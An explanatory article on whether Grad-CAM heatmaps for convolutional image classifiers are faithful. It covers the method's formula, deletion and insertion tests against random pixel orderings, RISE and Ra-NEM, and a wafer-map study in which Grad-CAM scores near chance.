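# Grad-CAM faithfulness in convolutional networks: why heatmaps can score no better than random pixel orderings

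## What Grad-CAM computes and what faithfulness means

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) draws a heatmap over an image to show which regions drove the decision of a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier. The heatmaps often look sensible, with warm colours on the dog when the network classifies the image as "dog". In some experiments, however, deleting pixels in the heatmap's order lowers the network's confidence no faster than deleting them at random. For the plant-disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* (2026), random deletion lowered confidence faster.

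Results vary across networks and image sets. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), for instance, reports that Grad-CAM clearly beats a random order on images of hand signs. The question matters because Grad-CAM is so widely used. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and it has been cited more than 20,000 times, according to Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024). Jia, Zhao and Li report in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) that practitioners in industrial inspection usually train the strongest classifier available, then add whichever heatmap method is convenient.

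### Feature maps, logits and pooling

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of small filters that slide across the layer's input, and each filter produces a high value wherever a certain pattern occurs. The values from one filter form a grid of cells called a feature map, or channel. Filters in early layers respond to edges and textures, while filters in late layers respond to things more like object parts. The grids usually get smaller in later layers. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier used in many of the experiments below, produces 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. When a map is scaled up to the size of the image, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

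The rest of the network turns these maps into one number per class, called the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Grad-CAM uses the logit of the class in question, before the softmax.

To compute logits from its feature maps, VGG-16 flattens them into one long list and passes it through fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling instead, mainly because fully connected layers tend to overfit. Pooling replaces each feature map with its mean over all cells, so a 14 × 14 map becomes a single number that measures how strongly its pattern occurs across the image. In that first design, each class had its own feature map, whose mean went straight into the softmax. Later networks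 added a linear layer between the pooling and the softmax, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the means.

### The formula, step by step

Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $y^c$ for the logit of class $c$. Grad-CAM begins with the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, the rate at which the logit would change if the activation in that one cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradient over all cells of the map:

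$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This step produces one weight per channel. A positive weight means that more of the channel's pattern would, on average, raise the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearisation of the network downstream of the chosen layer, which means it treats everything between the feature maps and the logit as if it were a weighted sum. They found that taking the mean of the gradients worked better than taking the maximum.

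The weights contain no information about location. The next step brings location back by adding up the feature maps themselves, each multiplied by its weight:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only the features that raise the class's score, and expected negative cells to belong to other categories in the image. Without it, their maps sometimes spread beyond the target object and localised it less well. This reasoning concerns where the heatmap falls, but a cell with a negative value may still affect the logit considerably by lowering it.

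The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for VGG-16. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image, filling in the pixels between cell centres by blending the nearest cells. Subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, to fit a colour scale. Rescaling keeps the order of the pixels but removes the absolute size of the values, so a very weak map looks as vivid as a strong one. Jia and colleagues point out that if almost nothing positive survives the ReLU, rescaling cannot restore a meaningful ranking.

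Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, on the grounds that it offers the best compromise between object-level content and spatial detail. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which explains much of its appeal over methods that run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image.

A small example uses two 2 × 2 feature maps, written row by row as [4, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 2]. The first channel's pattern occurs in the top left corner and the second's in the bottom right. Suppose the averaged gradients are 0.5 for the first channel and −0.25 for the second. The weighted maps are then [2, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, −0.5], which sum to [2, 0; 0, −0.5]. ReLU changes the −0.5 to 0, and rescaling gives [1, 0; 0, 0]. The bottom right cell, which counted against the class, now has the same value as the two cells where neither channel was active, so any ranking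 of those three cells is arbitrary.

### CAM, and what Grad-CAM generalised

Grad-CAM grew out of an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. In such a network the logit is a weighted sum of means, with a learned weight $w^c_k$ for each channel (the bias term is set to zero). Because sums can be taken in any order, the same logit is also a sum over cells:

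$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The expression in the last brackets is the CAM heatmap, up to a constant factor. Its cells add up exactly to the logit, so each one is a true share of the score. In the toy example, the channel means are 1 and 0.5. If the network ends in global average pooling and its learned weights are 2 and −1, the logit is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The map before ReLU, [2, 0; 0, −0.5], also adds up to 1.5. After ReLU it adds up to 2, which no longer equals the logit. This breakdown of the score also applies only to cells. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the grid to get from cells to pixels, as Grad-CAM does.

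CAM works only with a particular architecture. To apply it to VGG-16 or the older, smaller AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers, add pooling, and retrain each network on 1.3 million images. In most cases this lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. VGG-16's top-1 error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two convolutional layers to recover most of the lost accuracy.

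Grad-CAM avoids all this by taking its weights from gradients, which exist for any differentiable network. Where CAM applies, the two methods give identical heatmaps after rescaling, except for Grad-CAM's ReLU. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient of the logit is $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell of map $k$, so its average over cells is also $w^c_k/Z$, and rescaling the heatmap removes the factor $1/Z$. On GoogLeNet, a classifier that already ends in pooling, Selvaraju and colleagues report the same localisation errors for both methods to the second decimal.

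In a network with fully connected layers, the gradient can vary from cell to cell, the average may not match the gradient at any cell, and the cells of the map may no longer add up to the logit. Grad-CAM therefore extends CAM's method to many networks for which CAM's guarantee does not hold, so whether the heatmap still describes the network's behaviour must be measured.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

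*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives a more concrete definition for heatmaps, which should identify all image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Here, faithfulness means the degree to which a heatmap ranks the pixels the network's output depends on above the rest.

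A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful because a person judges it against the picture. If the warm colours cover the tumour on a scan, the map looks right, because a doctor would use the tumour. The network may have used something else, and Poolpol and colleagues note that altering the highlighted region can then have little effect on the prediction. A method that always highlighted the most prominent object would look convincing on most photographs, whatever network it was supposed to explain.

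Conversely, a faithful map can highlight something that looks wrong, because the network may rely on a confounder, a feature that merely accompanies the class in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is consistent with the network having relied on faces and hair, although rebalancing such lopsided data would probably have helped even without a heatmap.

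Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words when its answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would not show how the model works.

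They add two qualifications that also apply to Grad-CAM. The first is that tests that erase the highest-ranked parts of an input rest on the assumptions that some parts matter more than others and that parts contribute independently. Independence is doubtful for images, because a network may recognize an object from one half when the other is missing. The second is that any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so a single counterexample proves little and faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Jia and colleagues go further and treat faithfulness as a joint property of the model, the heatmap method and the way the image is altered.

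### The evidence in the original paper

Selvaraju and colleagues tested both properties, but much of their evidence concerns plausibility. In the localisation tests, they kept the part of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared it with boxes drawn by people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM's first-guess localisation error was 56.5%, against 61.1% for a method based on plain pixel gradients and 70.9% for c-MWP, an earlier method that passes a signal backwards through the network. CAM's error was 57.2%, though it did slightly better than Grad-CAM when five guesses were allowed (45.1% against 46.4%). In a "pointing game", which checks whether the hottest point lies on the named object and whether the map correctly rejects absent objects, Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and c-MWP 60.3%. These are good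 results for a network trained without boxes. But the tests compare heatmaps with the object's position, and a network can recognise an object partly from its surroundings.

The human studies used a variant, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a detailed pixel-gradient image from Guided Backpropagation. In the first study, 43 online workers saw visualisations of pictures containing two kinds of object and were asked which of the two each one showed. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with Guided Backpropagation alone. In the second, 54 workers compared visualisations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive values favoured VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

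So people could pick out the better network by looking, though they could do so nearly as well without the Grad-CAM component. The studies also provide little evidence about the plain heatmap, since the fine detail in these pictures came from the other method. Later evidence on usefulness is mixed. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classification and related tasks, and found that heatmaps quite often had no effect on human performance or even worsened it, while self-reported trust often went up.

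Only one of the original experiments measured faithfulness directly. Selvaraju and colleagues made occlusion maps by covering one patch of an image at a time and recording how much the class score changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these maps and each type of heatmap over 2,510 photographs. A correlation of 1 means that two maps rank the parts of an image in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

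| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than prior methods, and it was when measured by correlation with occlusion rankings. But the correlation was only 0.254. Its square is about 0.06, so the heatmap's ordering accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in the occlusion ranking. A random ordering would have an average correlation of zero, so Grad-CAM did better than chance but fell far short of fully explaining what the network's score depended on.

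*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) uses this kind of check. It divides each image into 64 patches, removes them one at a time, and correlates the effect of each removal with the patch's Grad-CAM value. Patch size is important. When *NObSP* (2026) compared several class activation methods by altering individual pixels, all of them had correlations near zero. When it removed contiguous patches instead, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than the other methods. *NObSP* attributes the near-zero correlations to the heatmaps' original resolution, which is that of the last feature map and lacks the detail that a single-pixel test requires.

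## How the deletion test works and what a random ordering scores

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as their reference. These maps are made by covering one patch of the image at a time, so they can miss evidence that appears twice. If a network can recognise a dog from either ear, hiding one ear changes little, and neither ear looks important. The deletion test instead removes pixels cumulatively, from highest-ranked to lowest, and measures the class probability as it does so. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced it together with its counterpart, the insertion test.

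These tests do not depend on what people consider important, unlike comparisons with hand-drawn boxes. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) cite a 2016 forerunner that replaced whole blocks of pixels with random noise and stopped after about a sixth of the image.

### The two procedures

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Sort the pixels by their heatmap value, highest first.
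2. Run the intact image through the network and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Replace the next batch of pixels with the fill and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until only fill remains, plot the probability against the fraction of pixels replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

Write $x_k$ for the image after batch $k$ of $K$, and $p(x_k)$ for the class probability. Joining the points with straight lines gives

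$$\text{Deletion AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x_{k-1})+p(x_k)}{2}$$

The insertion test starts from an image of only fill, restores the original pixels in the same order, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Both the deletion and insertion areas are averages of the network's outputs along the way, with the two end points given half weight. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes this average for insertion. If the probability drops suddenly from 1 to 0, the Deletion AUC is the fraction of pixels removed before the drop.

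Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to zero, but began the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image. On a plain canvas, the network might classify an oval patch of restored pixels as a balloon, and blurring avoids such sharp outlines. They considered blurring too weak for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. Other papers use the mean colour, or the same blurred copy in both tests. The choice of fill has a large effect on the score. For one photograph of an albatross and one ranking, Hama and colleagues obtained Deletion AUCs from 0.270 with a black fill to 0.981 with a blurred one.

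The size of the batches also varies. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, used 224 batches of 224 pixels, and Jia and colleagues used 20 steps. According to the documentation of Xplique, a software library from the DEEL project, the number of steps and the share of pixels removed can change the score drastically. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) even reverses the direction, removing the least relevant pixels first, stopping at 90%, and treating a higher "deletion" score as better. Scores with the same name are therefore hard to compare across papers.

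The deletion and insertion tests use a heatmap only to rank the pixels, and Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, criticise them for ignoring its actual values. Squaring every value in a positive heatmap would change its colours considerably but leave its score the same. Grad-CAM's final rescaling therefore doesn't affect the score, but the ties that its ReLU creates can.

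### The score of a random ordering

A random ordering's score depends on how the network combines the evidence in the image. Three simplified networks show how widely the score can vary. Each gives a probability of 1 for the intact image and 0 for an image made entirely of fill.

In a network where each pixel contributes a fixed amount to the probability, regardless of which others have been removed, removing half the pixels in random order removes half the evidence on average. If the probability falls from 1 to 0, the average curve is a straight line and the area under it is 0.5. Hama and colleagues show that for any such additive function, the average curve is a straight line between the outputs for the original and the fully replaced input. A random ordering would therefore score 0.45 if the probability started at 0.9 and ended at 0.

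Another network relies on *m* evidence pixels, any one of which is enough. Its output survives until the last of them disappears. To see when that happens, scatter *m* points at random along a line from 0 to 1. They divide it into *m* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the last point lies on average one gap from the end, at *m*/(*m* + 1). That is also the expected Deletion AUC. (With *n* pixels in total, Hama and colleagues derive the exact average position of the last evidence pixel as *m*(*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1).)

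A fragile network needs all *m* pixels, so its class score collapses when the first of them is deleted. In a random ordering, the *m* pixels divide the deletion sequence into *m* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the collapse comes, on average, after a fraction 1/(*m* + 1) of the image has been deleted.

| How the output responds to deletion | Expected score of a random ordering | With *m* = 9 |
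|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to the evidence removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Survives until the last evidence pixel is gone | *m*/(*m* + 1) | 0.9 |
| Collapses when the first evidence pixel is gone | 1/(*m* + 1) | 0.1 |

Suppose there are nine evidence pixels. After a random ordering has removed half the image, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the nine remains and a 0.2% chance that all of them do. A network that needs only one of these pixels will almost certainly still have high confidence, while the confidence of a network that needs all nine will almost certainly have collapsed.

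Real networks lie somewhere in between, and Hama and colleagues cover the general case. They split the output into the effects of single inputs and the extra effects of groups. Write $\Delta_u$ for the change that appears only once the test has replaced every pixel in group $u$, beyond what smaller groups within it explain. Dividing their result by the number of points on the curve gives the expected average height for a random ordering:

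$$\mathbb{E}[\text{average height}] = \sum_{u}\frac{\Delta_u}{|u|+1}$$

Here $|u|$ is the number of pixels in the group, and the empty group contributes the output for the intact image. A single pixel's effect has a weight of one half, because on average it is present along half the curve. The effect of a pair has a weight of one third, because it appears only after both pixels have been deleted, which on average leaves a third of the curve.

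The softmax alone can move the random score far from 0.5. Suppose a two-class network favours the correct class by 10 logits on the intact image, and this lead falls linearly to −2 as the test deletes pixels. The probability of the correct class stays near 1 until the lead is almost gone, so the area under the probability curve is about 0.82. A very confident classifier can therefore give a random ordering a high Deletion AUC even if its logits are additive.

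A Deletion AUC therefore means little unless it is compared with a control, the score of a random ordering on the same network and images, with the same fill and step size. A score of 0.3 would be very good for the network with nine redundant pixels, where a random ordering scores 0.9. For the fragile network, the same score would be three times that of a random ordering, which would mean the heatmap ranks the important pixels late. The control is easy to compute by drawing a random permutation of the pixels for each image, running the same test, and averaging the results.

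### A check for published tables

When both tests use the same fill, a random ordering has the same expected score on each. Take an image of 100 pixels and any ordering. After 30 steps, the insertion test shows the 30 highest-ranked pixels and fill everywhere else. Now reverse the ordering and run the deletion test. After 70 steps it has removed the 70 lowest-ranked pixels, which leaves exactly the same image. The two curves pass through the same images in opposite directions, so they enclose the same area:

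$$\text{Insertion AUC}(\pi) = \text{Deletion AUC}(\text{reverse of }\pi)$$

A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists the same equivalence. A uniformly random ordering $\pi$ is as likely as its reverse, so its expected Insertion AUC equals its expected Deletion AUC. This holds however the pixels interact. For example, in the redundant network with nine evidence pixels, the insertion test restores the first evidence pixel a tenth of the way along on average. The probability stays at 1 from then on, so the expected Insertion AUC is again 0.9.

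The identity lets a reader check a table of results without rerunning anything. Jia and colleagues used a zero fill for both tests and reported random scores for four networks.

| Network | Random Deletion AUC | Random Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.508 | 0.494 |
| ResNet18 + CBAM | 0.498 | 0.492 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.480 | 0.480 |

The largest gap is 0.022, so the table passes. Small gaps can come from chance or from a rule that counts only one endpoint of the curve. A much larger gap would suggest an error or the use of two different fills. The check does not apply to Petsiuk and colleagues' original protocol, which uses a zero fill for deletion and a blurred fill for insertion.

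Some papers combine the tests by subtracting the Deletion AUC from the Insertion AUC. If both tests use the same fill, the identity implies that a random ordering has an expected difference of zero, whatever the network. Englebert and colleagues tested 2,000 ImageNet photographs without a random ordering, but they used the same blurred copy in both tests, as *FRInGe* (2026) does, so their results can be compared with zero. Grad-CAM's difference was 0.40 on VGG-16 and 0.35 on ResNet50, another common classifier, so it did clearly better than chance on these photographs.

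Random blobs would not explain this result either, because they also average zero if each pattern is as likely as its inverse. A fixed blob in the middle of every picture might score above zero, though, since photographers tend to put the subject near the centre. A positive difference therefore shows that the ranking contains useful information about where the evidence lies, but not that the information came from the network.

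### Ties and blank maps

The tests need a complete ordering of the pixels, which a heatmap does not always provide. In the extreme case, Grad-CAM's ReLU sets every value to zero and all the pixels tie. Jia and colleagues found such blank maps mainly on semiconductor wafers without defects.

The sorting routine still returns an order when the heatmap is blank. A stable sort keeps tied items in their original order, so it lists the pixels row by row from the top left corner, or from the bottom right if the program then reverses the list. Other routines order ties according to the algorithm's internal steps. Either way, the order carries no information about the network's decision, because any blank map of the same size would produce it, whatever the image or class.

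This row-by-row ordering is uninformative, but it isn't random like the control. It removes the sky before the ground and clears the image in one solid strip, while a random ordering removes pixels from all over the image, so the two can score quite differently. The equal-fill identity does not cover the row-by-row order either, because the program always deletes in the same direction. Breaking ties at random, ideally several times per image, would make a blank map score the same as the control on average.

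Partial ties are a milder version of the problem. If 60% of the pixels in an enlarged heatmap are zero, the sorting routine determines the last 60% of the deletion curve. This matters little if the probability has already collapsed by then, but if the network is still confident, a good part of the score depends on how the software orders tied pixels.

### How RISE builds its map

The paper that introduced the two tests also introduced a heatmap method, called RISE, which does well on them. RISE treats the network as a black box. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the class probability each time:

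1. Draw a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cut out a window at a random offset. The result is a soft mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and run it through the network.
4. After many masks, average them, weighting each by the probability it produced.

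For a pixel $\lambda$, the value of the map is

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $M_i$ is the mask in run $i$, $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, here 0.5. Apart from the soft edges, this is the network's average output when the pixel is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. If the probability averages 0.6 over the masks that show a pixel, the pixel gets a value of 0.6.

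Petsiuk and colleagues used coarse masks because hiding pixels independently can change the output erratically and would require far more samples to cover the possible masks. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, so RISE takes thousands of times more computation than Grad-CAM. With too few masks, the map becomes noisy.

On ImageNet, RISE had the best scores in all four comparisons. The other methods included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, and a sliding window that covers one square at a time.

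| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

The deletion scores look low, but the table has no random ordering for comparison, and a random ordering can score 0.1 on a fragile network. The results therefore rank the methods without showing how far any of them is from chance. RISE also has an advantage in the deletion test because it builds its map in nearly the same way, by blacking out parts of the image and recording the probability. When Englebert and colleagues used a blurred fill, RISE had a modest lead over Grad-CAM in the combined score, at 0.44 against 0.40 on VGG-16 and 0.39 against 0.35 on ResNet50.

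RISE is still a useful reference for Grad-CAM. If RISE's ranking beats chance by a wide margin and Grad-CAM's does not, the test could detect a good ranking on that network. RISE's success also suggests that a coarse map can still score well, since its masks start from a grid with fewer cells than VGG-16's 14 × 14 feature maps.

### Optimising the score directly

A method can also be trained to optimise the two areas used to judge heatmaps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with a method called Ra-NEM. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to score every pixel from the classifier's internal activations.

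During training, Ra-NEM picks a random number *k*, keeps the *k* highest-scoring pixels, replaces the rest, and runs the result through the classifier. The training rewards a high probability for the original class. Because every value of *k* is equally likely, the average reward estimates the Insertion AUC. Choosing the top *k* is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so Møller and colleagues add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation of the cut-off to compute gradients. The replacement pixels also vary at random between zero, a blurred copy of the image, and noise, which makes it harder for the second network to rely on the peculiarities of any one type.

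Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet images for each of four classifiers and tested on 1,000 others. The score was the Insertion AUC with a blurred fill minus the Deletion AUC with a zero fill. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.390 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Once trained, Ra-NEM took about 0.004 seconds per heatmap, while RISE took nearly 13 seconds.

Ra-NEM had the best score on three of the classifiers but came fifth on VGG-16, where it scored 0.139 less than RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking from what it learned in training, while most of the other methods use the classifier's output for the given image. The choice of fill changed the size of Ra-NEM's lead but did not remove it. On ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blurring, while RISE scored 0.267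 and 0.198.

Ra-NEM also did well on a related measure, the share of the image that must be removed before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, zeroing an average of 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order changed the class, compared with 24.2% in RISE's order. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes another method that learns the pixel order, and reports steeper deletion and insertion curves than those of competing methods on two vision transformers.

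The equation Insertion AUC = 1 − Deletion AUC in Møller and colleagues' paper is easy to confuse with the equal-fill identity. They define the deletion curve as one minus the output while the highest-ranked pixels remain, so their equation holds for every ranking and does not show how a random ordering would score.

These methods show how much better than Grad-CAM a heatmap can score. But even a perfectly optimised ranking can be the best at every stage only if the best set of *k* pixels always lies within the best set of *k* + 1. Møller and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for many networks. The most informative single patch of a dog might be an eye, while the best pair is an ear and the muzzle. Any ranking then has to do worse at one stage to do better at another, so a heatmap can miss the best score at some stages without misdescribing the network.

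## The wafer-map experiment: Grad-CAM at the level of random orderings

In May 2026, Jia and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM did about as well as a random ordering of pixels on two convolutional networks. The images were wafer maps, which show the chips on a silicon wafer that failed testing. Engineers use the pattern of failures to work out which manufacturing step went wrong. Researchers already use heatmaps on such images. For example, Khatun, Farid and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on the same collection of wafer maps and report that the regions Grad-CAM highlights align with physically meaningful defect shapes. Jia and colleagues asked instead whether the network's output depends on the highlighted pixels.

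### The images and the networks

The collection, WM-811K, contains 811,457 maps. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (Tolani, 2026) describes each map as a grid of codes in which 0 marks the background around the wafer, 1 a working chip and 2 a failed one. Jia and colleagues used about 172,000 maps in nine classes. Eight classes are defect patterns, such as Center (a cluster in the middle), Edge-Ring (failures around the rim) and Scratch (a line). The ninth, None, covers wafers without a systematic pattern, though some of their chips may have failed.

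Tolani counts about 25,500 maps with a defect pattern, so roughly 85% of the maps in the experiment belong to None. A classifier that always predicted None would be about 85% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the nine classes, is a better measure of what the networks learned.

Jia and colleagues resized every map to 64 × 64 pixels and split them by production lot, so that no lot appeared in both the training and the test images. They trained four types of network from scratch, three times each, with different random seeds.

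| Network | Heatmap | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | Grad-CAM on the output of the last attention module | 95.7% | 90.1% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM on the last dense block | 96.2% | 90.1% |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM on the final stage | 95.3% | 82.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout over all 12 layers | 92.8% | 79.9% |

ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks. The CBAM modules in ResNet18+CBAM rescale its feature maps to emphasise some channels and positions. Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny are transformers, which use attention to pass information between parts of the image. Swin-Tiny produces grids of features that shrink from stage to stage, so Grad-CAM can be applied to it much as to a convolutional network. ViT-Tiny cuts the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and collects information from them in one summary vector, which it uses to predict the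 class. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to that vector. This estimate does not take into account which class the network predicted.

Jia and colleagues tested each trained network on 22 images per class, or 198 in total, which gives 594 measurements for each type of network. They deleted or inserted pixels in 20 steps of about 205 pixels and recorded the probability of the predicted class. Both tests used a fill value of zero, which is also the code for background on a wafer map, so deleting a chip leaves a hole in the wafer.

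### Scores against the random control

Jia and colleagues ran the random control on one trained network of each type.

| Network and heatmap | Deletion AUC | Random deletion | Insertion AUC | Random insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
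| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.480 |

On ResNet18+CBAM, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowered the area by only 0.012 compared with deleting them at random. On DenseNet121, Grad-CAM did worse than random by 0.036. In the insertion test, Grad-CAM beat random by 0.039 on ResNet18+CBAM but differed from random by less than 0.01 on the other two networks. Attention Rollout beat random by more than 0.2 on both tests.

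Jia and colleagues measured the random control on only one training run per network, which matters when the gaps are this small. ResNet18+CBAM's Deletion AUC was 0.486, 0.512 and 0.485 across its three runs, so one run scored above the random 0.498. DenseNet121's control came from its worst run. Its other two runs scored 0.514 and 0.519, much closer to the random 0.508. Random scores could also differ between runs.

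The Swin-Tiny network with seed 42, the seed listed for the control, failed to learn and had a balanced accuracy of 23.4%. Jia and colleagues replaced it with a network using seed 7, and the Swin-Tiny score in the control table matches the replacement's score.

### Whether the gaps exceed sampling error

The reported spread gives a rough estimate of the sampling error. ResNet18+CBAM's Deletion AUC had a standard deviation of 0.270 across images. Dividing by the square root of 198 gives a standard error of 0.019 for one run's average. This is somewhat too large, because every sample contains 22 images of each class, so differences between the classes do not make the average less certain. Using the per-class averages to remove that part of the spread leaves a standard deviation of about 0.19 and a standard error of about 0.013 for all three networks with Grad-CAM.

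If the random score's standard error is about as large as the heatmap score's, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.019. ResNet18+CBAM's gap of 0.012 is well within that. The gaps for DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny are borderline, at about two standard errors in opposite directions. Attention Rollout's gap of 0.259 is more than ten standard errors. Both orderings were scored on the same images, so comparing them image by image would be more precise, but it would require the random scores for individual images.

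The two random columns should agree because both tests used the same fill. They differ by at most 0.022, which is consistent with an error of this size. Averaging them gives a slightly steadier estimate of chance: 0.495 for ResNet18+CBAM, 0.501 for DenseNet121 and 0.464 for Swin-Tiny. Using the average reduces Swin-Tiny's advantage on deletion from 0.035 to 0.024.

For a random ordering, the Insertion AUC minus the Deletion AUC has an expected value of zero, so this difference can be compared with chance over all three training runs.

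| Network and heatmap | Deletion AUC, three runs | Insertion AUC, three runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.534 | +0.039 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.511 | −0.014 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.480 | +0.048 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | +0.482 |

If the two scores vary independently from image to image, each difference has a standard error of about 0.015. On that assumption, Grad-CAM looks slightly better than chance on Swin-Tiny and probably on ResNet18+CBAM, but not on DenseNet121. Three training runs are too few to be sure of effects this small. Even if the effects are real, they are only about a tenth of the 0.40 difference that Englebert and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on photographs with VGG-16, using a blurred fill.

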